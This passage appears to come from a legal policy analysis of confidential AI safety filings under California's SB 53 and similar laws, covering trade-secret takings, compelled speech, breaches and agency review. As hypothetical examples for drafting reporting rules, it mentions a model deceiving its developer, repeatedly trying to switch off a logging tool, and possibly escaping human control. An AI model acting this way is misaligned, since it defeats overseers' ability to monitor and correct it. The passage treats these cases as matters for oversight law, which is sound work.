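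The day after it sued, xAI posted a brief summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more. California said xAI had no standing to sue, but would not rule out taking action against the company. Judge Jesus Bernal found that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could bring the case, according to PPC Land.

xAI makes its takings claim in two forms. It argues that California is simply appropriating its property, as if the state had built a road across its land. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on that theory. xAI also argues that the law is a "regulatory taking", meaning that it interferes with the property so severely that it has a similar effect. Courts decide such claims by weighing the economic damage, the character and purpose of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations.

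Hattingh doubts that xAI could have expected secrecy, because there was no established practice of protecting summaries of AI training data and regulation was likely. xAI's position is stronger for models it released before the law existed, since it can no longer avoid the duty to disclose by keeping them off the California market.

On March 4, 2026, Bernal declined to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He did not need to decide whether the law takes trade secrets, because xAI had not shown that it had any at stake. The company's complaint said that differences between AI developers' datasets matter to competition, but it did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that xAI cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations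 and hypotheticals".

The ruling leaves xAI room to try again with better evidence. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets.

xAI came closer on its First Amendment claim. Bernal found that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, rather than report to the government. Under the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, such a law usually faces strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. Bernal thought it probably did, because the summaries help people choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He rejected xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility"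 of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

The company also argued that AB 2013 was too vague because it did not define words such as "dataset". Bernal was not persuaded, partly because xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered that xAI had not identified a specific secret that it would have to reveal. In its reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends, as Popular AI reports. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the Ninth Circuit rules, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief,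 so a victory for xAI would not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

If AB 2013 had required xAI to file its summary confidentially, the company's takings claim would have been much weaker, because rivals would have learned nothing from the filing. But confidentiality would also have defeated the law's purpose of informing customers. SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use can still be useful when kept secret, because officials can act on a warning without making it public.

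Companies can redact trade secrets from the documents SB 53 requires them to publish, so those documents are also safer from a takings claim than AB 2013's summaries. Hattingh adds that the public interest is easier to see when a law aims to prevent mass casualties.

Confidential filing can also help opponents of publication. Hattingh counts it in xAI's favour that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need for information. So a state that already receives a document in confidence may have to explain why the public needs to see it too. Legislators who want some documents published should state what the public can do with them that an agency cannot.

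### How a promise of secrecy limits later publication

Suppose California keeps its filings secret until 2032, when the Legislature responds to an accident by making all the old ones public. Under *Monsanto*, developers' right to compensation would depend heavily on what the state had promised when they filed.

SB 53's public-records exemption lets Cal OES withhold the filings but does not forbid their release. That is a weaker promise than the one Congress gave pesticide makers in 1972. A developer would also cite the rule limiting access to internal-use summaries, the duty to consider trade secrets before sharing reports, and Cal OES's statement that people can submit reports "confidentially". A court might find that these together amount to an express promise, though each is limited. Developers have a better argument in New York, where the law requires the state's office to accept the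 summaries confidentially.

As earlier sections explain, a ban on disclosure would help a company sue to stop a release, and a written assurance of secrecy would help a federal agency withhold a copy under Exemption 4. But these clearer promises would also make it more expensive for the state to allow disclosure later.

Compensating companies for published trade secrets may cost little. Many facts about safety failures are not trade secrets, and the government would not owe compensation for publishing them even if the agency had promised to keep them secret. Technical secrets can also lose their value quickly in a fast-moving industry. A description of a monitoring system that a company replaced four years ago might be worth little to a rival. But a legislature cannot know the cost in advance, and the threat of dozens of lawsuits might discourage it from publishing anything.

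Hattingh argues that expectations about secrecy become harder to change as companies build their strategies on them, so that legislators have an opportunity to set those expectations while the industry is young. A state can do so by promising secrecy on limited terms.

### Keeping the power to publish

The 1978 pesticide law shows how a government can reserve the power to publish trade secrets. It generally kept manufacturing processes secret, but allowed the EPA to disclose them if this was "necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". Companies that submitted data afterward knew about the exception. Massachusetts allowed disclosure of information about cigarettes if it "could" reduce a health risk, a much looser condition that almost any such information would meet. A power to publish only when necessary is easier to defend and less likely to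 frighten companies into writing vague reports.

Time limits also let companies know what to expect. The pesticide law gave companies ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients and, for most other data, a right to compensation from rivals for 15 years after submission. Those periods reflect the decades that a pesticide can take to develop and sell. For AI filings, the three-year limit in the model clause proposed earlier would let most contents become public without the government breaking a promise of confidentiality. The agency could still withhold trade secrets after three years, so courts would rarely need to decide whether disclosure is a taking.

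If a state has already promised more secrecy than it wants, it can amend the law for future filings without having to compensate the companies that submit them. Congress did this in 1978, and the Supreme Court upheld the new terms for data submitted from then on. In 1975, Congress had also tried to extend its earlier promise back to data from 1970, but the Court considered only what companies could expect when they submitted the data.

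Developers might answer that they created the underlying technology before the change. This argument is stronger for a cigarette recipe unchanged for decades than for a summary of recent risk assessments, which a company writes anew every few months.

A state can also limit its promise of confidentiality to passages that the company marks as trade secrets when it files, and require the company to explain why in a sentence. The possible taking in *Monsanto* covered only data that the company had marked. Without a required explanation, companies would probably mark everything.

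These terms could join the model clause as three more paragraphs:

> (e) The agency may publish any part of a filing if it finds, in writing, that publication is necessary to prevent death, serious injury or major property damage, and that a less detailed warning would not be enough. It must first give the company a chance to object, unless delay would increase the danger.
>
> (f) This Act is the agency's only promise of confidentiality. The terms in force on the day a company files apply to that filing.
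>
> (g) The agency may not use a trade secret in a filing to help the company's competitors, except as paragraph (e) allows.

Paragraph (f) would stop a reassuring sentence on an agency's website from being treated as a broader promise. It would also prevent the legislature from quietly reducing the protection of old filings. Drafters who don't want that restriction could omit the paragraph's second sentence and accept the risk of paying compensation.

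Any ban on disclosure would need an exception matching paragraph (e). The paragraph would not guarantee that the state wins a case like *Philip Morris*, because a developer could still argue that the state gave it nothing in return for its trade secrets. But an agency that had to explain why a particular warning was necessary would have better evidence than Massachusetts had.

### Leaks, misuse and breaches

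A company can lose a trade secret even if the agency never decides to publish it. An agency employee might give a filing to a reporter, or use it to get a job with one of the company's rivals. An official who reads that an unreleased model has a serious flaw could sell shares in its developer before investors find out. The takings argument may not help the company in these cases, because courts generally apply it only to acts the government has authorised.

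"Need to know" rules reduce these risks by limiting the number of readers. If only four people at Cal OES need the internal-use summaries for their work, their colleagues have no right to open them, and investigators can start with those four if there is a leak. But the rule doesn't stop those four people from passing the contents on. SB 53 also doesn't specify who decides which staff need access, and it doesn't require a record of who reads each summary.

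The pesticide law went further by making it a crime for government employees and contractors to wrongfully disclose confidential data. It also barred the EPA from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. An AI law could include similar penalties, with an exception for employees who report wrongdoing to an authorised body. It could also bar officials who read the filings from trading developers' shares, and from working for a developer for a year after leaving government.

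Rules for agency staff do little to stop hackers. In 2016 intruders broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' earnings announcements before publication. The commission later alleged that traders made more than $4 million from the information. In January 2024 an intruder got into a system where CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the data, but it had to warn the companies that this was possible.

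An agency that collects AI safety filings would be a similar target, because a single break-in could expose the weaknesses of every large developer. It should encrypt the filings, keep them off its ordinary email and file systems, log each time someone opens one, and delete copies it no longer needs. The law should require it to tell affected companies promptly about a breach, so they can fix any weakness a filing describes.

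Companies could also keep the most dangerous details in their own files and show them to officials on request, as New York's power plants do with their security audits. That would limit the damage from a breach, but the law would need to penalise companies for destroying the records.

### The Fourth Amendment and bulk reporting

Even if its filings stay confidential, a company could object under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge temporarily blocked a city law that required home-rental platforms to hand over monthly data about their hosts and listings. He found that the platforms had a protected interest in keeping their business records private, and that the city could not demand so many records without suspecting particular hosts or giving a more specific justification. Requiring an AI company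 to summarize its own risk assessments is a much narrower demand than requiring a monthly copy of its customer records. The objection would be stronger if a state demanded logs of every conversation with a model. A drafter can reduce the risk by limiting requests to the records that the agency needs to check a particular filing, and by letting the company challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker without first risking a penalty.

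## Meeting the compelled-speech objection

The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California, held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) that a company can raise a First Amendment objection to a report even if only the government will read it. Confidentiality makes a reporting duty easier to defend because it lightens the burden on the company, but courts have usually given more weight to the report's required content than to its audience.

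### Confidential assessments of harm to children

In 2022 California passed a law to protect children's privacy online. A business had to write an assessment of each service or feature that children were likely to use, and the law listed eight questions to consider. Some were about the business's own practices, such as collecting sensitive information about children or using design features to keep them online longer. Others were about whether children might come across "harmful, or potentially harmful" content or contacts. The business then had to make a plan, with a timetable, to reduce the risks before children could use the service, and give the Attorney General a copy of the assessment on request.

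NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued to block the law. California argued that the assessments stayed confidential even after the Attorney General received them. Judge Milan Smith, writing for all three judges, answered that the state had cited no authority for exempting confidential reports from the First Amendment. The Supreme Court had already applied the amendment to donor lists that charities filed only with the state.

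Smith then applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions on a controversial subject and act as censors for the state. At the hearing, California had suggested that a company could assess the risk without deciding which material was harmful. Its example was a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more content about them. Smith replied that the company could not tell whether the extra content was a risk without first deciding what sort of content about eating disorders harms children.

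The assessment requirement probably failed strict scrutiny because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal laws. Smith accepted that confidentiality might make the requirement narrower, because it reduced the burden of speaking on controversial issues. But he said secret assessments might do little to inform the public about how companies use children's data. A state should therefore justify a confidential filing by how officials will use it, not by the public's need to know.

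One passage in the opinion helps states that want AI safety filings. Smith wrote that requiring businesses to measure certain risks from their services and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem". The problem in this case was that the risk was children seeing disfavored speech. He also left open whether California could impose a requirement that covered only design features and sensitive data.

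### Confidential donor lists

Smith relied on the Supreme Court case *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money in the state to file a federal tax form with the names and addresses of their major donors, generally people who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The state said it would keep the forms confidential, but during the lawsuit the foundation found nearly 2,000 of them on the Attorney General's public website. Its expert also found that he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address.

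The Court struck down the requirement, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure rule to be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. Unlike strict scrutiny, it does not require the rule to be the least restrictive option. The majority disagreed about whether to apply strict scrutiny, but all six justices found that California's rule was not narrowly tailored.

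About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and nearly all had to send in the form. California said it needed the forms to investigate fraud, but its investigators rarely used them to start a case and could have asked a suspected charity for its list. Roberts concluded that the state's real interest was mostly administrative convenience. He also wrote that a promise of confidentiality reduces the burden of disclosure but does not eliminate it.

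That case was about freedom of association. People may stop giving to an unpopular cause if they think a leak could expose them to harassment. An internal-use risk summary describes a company's view of its own model and does not reveal who supports a cause, so a developer could not assume that a court would apply exacting scrutiny. The developer's argument for that standard would be stronger if a state made companies name the employees who disagreed with an assessment, or the outside groups those employees belonged to. A drafter can avoid this by asking for the substance of a disagreement without the names.

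The Court's reasoning about tailoring is more useful to a developer. SB 53 does not make Cal OES review internal-use risk summaries, so the agency might collect them for three years and never act on one. A developer could then compare them to the unused donor forms. The state would have a good answer, but only if somebody reads the summaries. It could say that investigators knew which charities existed and could ask for a list when they needed it, whereas Cal OES cannot ask about an unreleased model it has never heard of.

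Leaks also matter in a First Amendment case, where the access logs and other security measures recommended in the previous section would be evidence that the state's promise of secrecy is real.

### A hedge fund and its regulator

The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the audience in *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brown, 2011). Investment managers with at least $100 million in securities must report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. The SEC publishes the reports unless it grants an exemption or agrees to keep the information confidential. To get confidential treatment, a manager must give the SEC the information, describe its investment strategy and explain why publication would do harm.

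Full Value was a hedge fund that bought shares in companies to influence how they were run. It feared that publishing its holdings would push up the price of shares it was still buying. It asked for secrecy but refused to tell even the SEC what it owned. The SEC turned down the request, and the fund went to court.

The judges held that it was too early to rule on publication, because the SEC might still keep the holdings secret if the fund applied properly, but they decided that the fund had to give the information to the SEC. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that the agency was the fund's "only audience" and that the rule was not a disguised attempt to suppress unpopular ideas. She compared it to the duty to file a tax return, and asked only whether the rule was a rational way to decide which information deserved protection.

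The fund also lost its claim that disclosure to the SEC was a taking. Brown reasoned that a trade secret keeps its value when its owner gives it to someone who has to protect it. The rules were also in force before the fund passed the $100 million threshold, so it could not reasonably have expected to avoid them. A developer that passes SB 53's revenue threshold after the law took effect would probably lose for the same reasons.

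This is the best precedent for a state that wants confidential filings, but it has limits. It concerned a list of shares and their market value, which is plain fact, while a risk assessment includes judgments. Brown also relied on a tradition of treating securities regulation differently under the First Amendment, and the decision does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois.

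### Drug prices in Oregon

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit again considered reports filed with an agency. When a drug costs $100 or more for a month's supply and its price rises by at least 10% in a year, an Oregon law requires the manufacturer to report its costs, revenue and profit, and the "factors that contributed to the price increase". Oregon publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, challenged the law and won in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit reversed.

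Judge Lucy Koh, who wrote the majority opinion, compared two ways of choosing the level of review:

- **PhRMA's approach** treats a report to an agency like a message to the public. Courts apply strict scrutiny unless the report counts as commercial speech.
- **Oregon's approach** reserves strict scrutiny for reports that make a company state a political or ideological opinion. Courts review ordinary regulatory reports more leniently.

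Koh preferred Oregon's approach, which the Eighth and D.C. Circuits had followed. She said PhRMA's approach would probably subject American charities' annual tax returns to strict scrutiny, because a charity's account of its work and finances is not commercial. It could also lead courts to review a yearly report to a regulator more strictly than the same information in a television advertisement. But she did not have to choose between them because Oregon's law survived under both, so the question is still open in the Ninth Circuit.

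The law survived PhRMA's challenge because the reports describe products on sale, so Koh treated them as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. She found that Oregon had a substantial interest in helping buyers negotiate, and that common sense showed information about prices and costs would help. PhRMA objected that the law left out other companies in the supply chain, but under this test a state may address one part of a problem at a time.

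PhRMA also argued that explaining a price increase required an opinion. Koh disagreed, because a manufacturer only had to report what it had in fact considered. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point. He thought a company's reasons for its prices were not commercial speech, though he accepted that the state could require basic facts such as prices and sales revenue.

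PhRMA complained that the reports would expose its members' internal decisions, but Koh noted that PhRMA had cited no authority for considering confidentiality in a First Amendment case. An AI developer with the same complaint about its risk summaries would do better to raise it as a trade-secret claim.

The takings part of the decision bears on the previous section's question of whether permission to sell a product is a benefit that a government can grant in exchange for trade secrets. The Supreme Court said yes for pesticides and no for raisins. Koh decided that drugs were closer to pesticides, because manufacturers choose to sell in a heavily regulated market and know the terms. Oregon law had also allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest since 1987. Bea agreed that the takings claim failed.

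California could cite this decision if it began to publish AI safety filings. But the federal government has regulated drugs since 1906, and frontier developers have no comparable history of regulation. Oregon's law also reserves a power to publish trade secrets in the public interest, which SB 53 does not. PhRMA lost partly because it argued that every possible publication would be a taking. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and Oregon had not published any of them. A company could still sue if the state published its secret.

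PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The petition raises questions about both speech and takings (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*). On June 22, 2026, the Court invited the federal government to give its views. About 70% to 75% of cases that reach this stage eventually get a hearing, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan, 2026), an article for a legal foundation that opposes Oregon's law. Legal experts think a decision could affect other industries, according to *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026).

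PhRMA's petition (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as applying intermediate scrutiny to all reporting requirements about specific products. Koh's opinion is more cautious because she relied on the close link between these reports and drug sales. That link is missing for a model that a company uses only internally, so a Supreme Court ruling for Oregon on the same ground would not settle how courts should review risk summaries about internal use.

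### Measurements and contested opinions

The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a different kind of report in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report whether and how their terms of service defined "hate speech or racism", "extremism or radicalization" and similar categories. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech, because a company had to describe its practices in the state's language and implicitly give its opinion on how to moderate controversial content. It suggested that California could instead have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories, without making them define the categories in public.

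Koh later explained that this case and the children's privacy case both depended on the political nature of the required opinions. Oregon's law differs because people argue about what counts as hate speech whether or not they use social media, while the cost of distributing a drug means little apart from its sale.

The latest ruling in this line concerns greenhouse gases. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered two laws that require large companies to disclose climate information. The plaintiffs included the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The table is based on Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

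| Required information | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Emissions from sources the company owns or controls (Scope 1) | California may require it |
| Emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys (Scope 2) | California may require it |
| Other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers (Scope 3) | The requirement probably violates the First Amendment |
| Financial risks to the company from climate change | The requirement probably violates the First Amendment |

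The first reports on Scope 1 and 2 emissions were due the next day (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

This division is consistent with a distinction between measurement and judgment. A company can calculate its own emissions from its fuel and electricity use, but it has to estimate what its suppliers and customers emit, and a report on financial risk requires predictions. An AI company can likewise count how often its model tried to switch off a logging tool, but it has to predict what a thief might do with a copy of it.

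The ruling on financial risk is the most damaging recent development for AI safety filings, because both kinds of report ask a company to describe risks that have not yet caused harm. A state could reply that the climate reports were meant for publication and concerned a company's finances, whereas AI safety filings go to officials and concern physical danger. But under the ruling, a state cannot make a document a routine business disclosure just by calling it a "risk report."

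### No ruling yet on AI safety filings

No court appears to have ruled on whether the filing duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 violate the First Amendment. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. xAI's lawsuit over training-data summaries concerns publication, so a decision in that case may not settle the question for confidential filings.

Scholars and campaigners disagree about how far the 2024 ruling on children's privacy reaches. Eric Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief in the case, believes it casts doubt on other laws that require risk assessments, including AI laws. In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, he calls such assessments a "pro-censorship regulatory tool". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California, ties the ruling to a company's duty to evaluate whether its data practices steer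 children toward harmful content (*Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC*, 2024).

The opinion supports the narrower reading. Another group had warned the court that a ruling against California would threaten similar assessments across the country, and Smith called that concern misguided. But he wrote only that other assessments "might" be acceptable, and the later climate ruling gives Goldman's view some support.

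The AI developer xAI filed a brief supporting PhRMA in the Supreme Court. According to Morgan, xAI argues that if Oregon's law is constitutional, a government can make any private party hand over any information the state thinks consumers might find interesting. This objection is weaker against SB 53, because its filings exist to warn officials about mass casualties rather than to satisfy consumers' curiosity.

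### How courts might review each duty

The likely level of review depends on whether the Ninth Circuit, or the Supreme Court, adopts Oregon's approach or PhRMA's. The table gives the probable result for a challenge in California. Judges in New York and Illinois follow the precedents of other appeals courts and could decide differently.

| Duty | Under Oregon's approach | Under PhRMA's approach |
|---|---|---|
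| Report a critical safety incident | Lenient review | Intermediate scrutiny if the model is on sale; perhaps strict scrutiny if the company uses it only internally |
| Summarize an assessment the company has already made | Lenient review, or intermediate scrutiny at most | Probably strict scrutiny, because internal use involves no sale |
| Write a new assessment | Strict scrutiny if the subject is politically contested; otherwise lenient review or intermediate scrutiny | Probably strict scrutiny |

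Under PhRMA's approach, a report about an AI model on the market may count as commercial speech and get less First Amendment protection, because the model has customers. Oddly, a report on a more dangerous model that the company has not released might get full protection.

SB 53 requires four items in an incident report, and a developer would probably challenge the requirement to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. To report that a model deceived its developer, the company has to conclude that the model's behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. It might consider "deception" a misleading word for a software fault and cite *X Corp.* to argue that the state cannot make it describe its product in the state's terms.

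The state would answer that businesses routinely file accident reports. Medical device makers report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, and other companies report train crashes and chemical spills. A developer can also explain in the report that it rejects the word "deception". The state would probably win this argument. It would have a fair chance even under strict scrutiny, because it has a compelling interest in learning when a company has lost control of a model and usually has no other way to find out.

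The reporting duty is also well tailored. It arises only after something has gone wrong, so the state isn't collecting documents from everyone in case they prove useful. Confidentiality reduces the burden further, because the company doesn't have to announce its failure to customers in terms it disputes. It also does little to undermine the law's purpose, since officials can respond to an emergency without publishing the report.

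**Summaries of existing assessments.** In the hypothetical assessment described earlier, the number of times the model tried to switch off a logging tool is a measurement. The staff's conclusion that the remaining risk was acceptable is an opinion. But the state can argue that the company only has to report what its staff concluded, just as Oregon's manufacturers report what they considered when they raised a price.

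The developer could reply that the state prompted the opinion, because one section of SB 53 makes the company form it, by requiring the company to publish and follow a framework, and another section requires a summary of it. California would say that the company chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, which is a weakness in other ways but helps the state in a First Amendment case.

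Under strict scrutiny, the developer would propose a less restrictive rule, such as letting Cal OES request a summary when it suspects a problem. The state's best answer is again that Cal OES does not know which models exist. The state would also have difficulty justifying why only large developers have to file summaries. A law can survive intermediate scrutiny despite such gaps, but under strict scrutiny a developer could argue that an equally powerful model is just as much of a concern when its owner earns $400 million a year.

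Confidentiality probably helps the state most with this duty. Staff can write frankly about a risk without the company having to defend each sentence in public, and the state can show that it chose a milder option than publication. Both points are weaker if the agency has leaked earlier filings.

SB 53 does not directly order developers to assess risk. If a later law required every large developer to assess how likely its models are to escape human control, a skeptical developer could argue that experts disagree about whether this could happen at all, and that the state was making it treat the possibility as serious. The developer would cite the ruling on climate-related financial risk.

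The developer could draw an even closer comparison to the children's privacy case if the assessment covered expert-level help with weapons. A chatbot gives that help in words, so the developer would have to decide which words are too dangerous, as websites had to decide which content harmed children. If the same section also required the developer to block those answers, it could add that the state was using it as a censor.

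The state would reply that chemists can judge whether instructions would help someone make a nerve agent without taking a political position. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, so it does not single out ordinary discussion of chemistry. The state could add that a duty to test a product mainly regulates conduct, and that reporting the results is incidental.

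The outcome is hard to predict, and this duty is the riskiest of the three. Confidentiality helps less here, because the company objects to having to form and write down an opinion at all. California lost the children's privacy case even though the assessments were confidential.

A developer might also cite confidential filing when challenging SB 53's publication requirements. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the developer could argue that filing the same information with Cal OES would be less restrictive than publishing it. As a middle course, an AI law could let the agency publish selected facts from companies' filings, provided it dealt with any trade secrets. The Supreme Court suggested a similar approach in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), which struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had reached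 charities. The Court suggested that the state could instead publish the financial forms that the fundraisers filed.

### Wording that lowers the risk

A drafter can avoid many of these disputes by asking for events, measurements and past decisions. The table gives some examples.

| Riskier wording | Safer wording | Why it is safer |
|---|---|---|
| "Assess whether the model could harm society" | "Run the following tests and report the results" | It requires conduct and measurements rather than an opinion |
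| "Explain why the model is safe" | "State what the developer concluded and the reasons it recorded at the time" | The company reports its own past decision |
| "Harmful" or "extremist" outputs | Deaths, injuries, property damage or stolen model weights | The company doesn't have to judge ideas |
| "Describe any deceptive behavior" | "Describe any action by the model that disabled or avoided a control" | The company can describe the event without accepting a disputed label |
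| "Identify and block dangerous answers" | Separate sections on testing, reporting and safeguards | A court that objects to the safeguards can leave the reports in place |

Numbering each item that a report must contain, and adding a clause that preserves the rest if one is struck down, would also make it easier for courts to remove only an invalid item. Oregon's manufacturers directed their argument at a single item, the factors behind a price increase, but the trial judge struck down the whole list. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to correct this, though it noted that courts should normally remove only the invalid part of a law.

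The legislature should also record why the agency needs to have each item before anything goes wrong. A general statement that transparency is valuable would do little to justify a confidential filing. The legislature could answer the developer's most obvious alternative, that the agency request information when it needs it, by finding that officials cannot request information about models they do not know exist.

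Three more paragraphs could extend the model clause from the previous sections:

> (h) A summary must state the date, methods and results of each assessment, and any conclusion the developer reached. The developer may use its own terms and may state that it disagrees with any term in this Act.
>
> (i) The agency must review each summary within 60 days and record any action it takes in response.
>
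> (j) Each item that this Act requires in a report or summary is separate. If a court finds one item invalid, the others remain in force.

A drawback of paragraph (h) is that a company that wants to reveal little could run its tests and avoid recording a conclusion. Cal OES would then learn that a model had tried to switch off a logging tool 12 times, but not whether the company's staff were worried. A law could require the company to record who approved continued use of the model, and on what conditions. That requirement would be easier to defend than a demand for the company's opinion of the danger, because it asks for a record of a business decision.

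## Getting safety information back out of the agency

A report that stays in Cal OES's files can help only the people who read it there. Other developers' monitoring tools may have the flaw it describes, and a hospital that uses the model may need to disconnect it. An agency can often tell them what they need to know without releasing the report. The best method depends on who needs the information and how soon.

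| Situation | Who needs to know | What the agency can send | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model or an attacker is still inside another organisation's computers | That organisation, and the police or CISA | The technical details that will help to stop it | Within hours |
| Other developers could have the same flaw | Their safety teams | A description of the failure and the repair, without the company's name | Within days |
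| The company may have broken the law | The Attorney General | The full report | After a first review |
| The company has repaired the flaw | The public | An account of the incident | After a few months |
| Similar incidents keep happening | Legislators and the public | Counts, causes and recommendations | Once a year |

### Review by expert staff

The agency first needs someone who understands the incident reports. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but does not define a review. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists how to sort incident information by urgency among the early choices that will affect for years how California manages AI risks. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since moved to Cal OES.

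A reviewer has to find out whether anyone is still in danger, whether other companies' systems could fail in the same way, and whether the repair removed the cause. The four items in a California incident report will rarely be enough to answer any of these questions. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) used advice from 23 experts to list what a report should contain after an attack on an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. The list includes the agent's memory, its tools, its degree of autonomy and the sequence of steps that led to the incident. They think the same description could also be used when the agent itself caused the harm.

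Companies may delete some of these records. European Union law requires certain AI logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues waren that a slow compromise could go unnoticed for longer than that. A reviewer therefore has to request records early, but SB 53 does not expressly give Cal OES the power to do so.

Cal OES may also have very few reviewers. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for its work on SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The agenda describes that work as setting up the channels for reports and summaries, and does not mention reading them.

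The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, asked for eight positions and $2.2 million. An analysis for the California Legislature had estimated that the department would need eight staff for all its duties under an earlier version of the bill, which included reviewing incident reports. The final law gave that review to Cal OES, but the department still asked for eight. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open, so the final numbers may differ.

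As a rough estimate, suppose seven large developers each file four summaries a year and each summary takes five working days to review, for a total of 140 days. If the developers also report nine incidents between them, and each takes ten days, the total rises to 230 days, about a year's work for one person. Two reviewers could manage this if they had no other duties, though they could not cover nights and weekends. If a wider definition of an incident brought in 100 reports a year, the same standard of review would take about five people.

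California may well adopt a wider definition. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requested recommendations on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. The November recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An official giving such an order would have to interpret an incident report correctly within hours.

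Cal OES could draw on outside experts. A law that Newsom signed in September creates a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and the state has until May 2027 to publish the application criteria. But SB 53 restricts internal-use risk summaries to "personnel" who need them, and it is unclear whether an outside expert qualifies. A drafter could explicitly include contractors, hold them to the same duty of secrecy, and bar them from reviewing companies that pay them.

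### Onward transmission

The table compares the powers to pass filings on, using the text from Counsel Stack for California and from IRMI for New York.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send them | The office may send them |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Not mentioned | The office may send them |
| Employee reports | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send them | Not mentioned |
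| Recipients | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
| Reasons to send | None listed | Severity, continuing risk, legal obligations and the need to coordinate, among others |

Suppose three developers' summaries describe the same fault in one supplier's monitoring tool. Nobody has had an incident yet, and none of the developers knows about the others. New York's office could send the summaries to CISA. Cal OES could argue that it may do the same, because California agencies may generally share records with another agency that keeps them confidential. But a court might conclude that the Legislature left summaries out on purpose, since it named two other kinds of document in the same sentence. A cautious lawyer would probably tell Cal OES to describe the fault in its own memo and leave out the companies' names.

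The omission also affects enforcement, because California's attorney general can sue a developer for a false statement in a summary but may never see that summary. New York's office must consider sending both reports and summaries to the state's attorney general, and the Illinois attorney general's staff can read the summaries if they need to.

"Appropriate state agencies" probably means California's own, so it is also unclear whether Cal OES could share information with New York's office. From 2027 the two offices will often receive reports of the same event, and companies may describe it differently to each.

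Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing regulators can often deal with the risks that a reporting system uncovers, without new powers over AI. A health department can act on a model that endangers patients, for example, provided someone tells it. Neither state's clause requires the agency to tell anyone, or the recipient to reply. A drafter could make the agency record whom it told and what they did about it. (The model clause's first paragraph deals with whether the copies stay exempt from records requests.)

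### Warnings to those at risk

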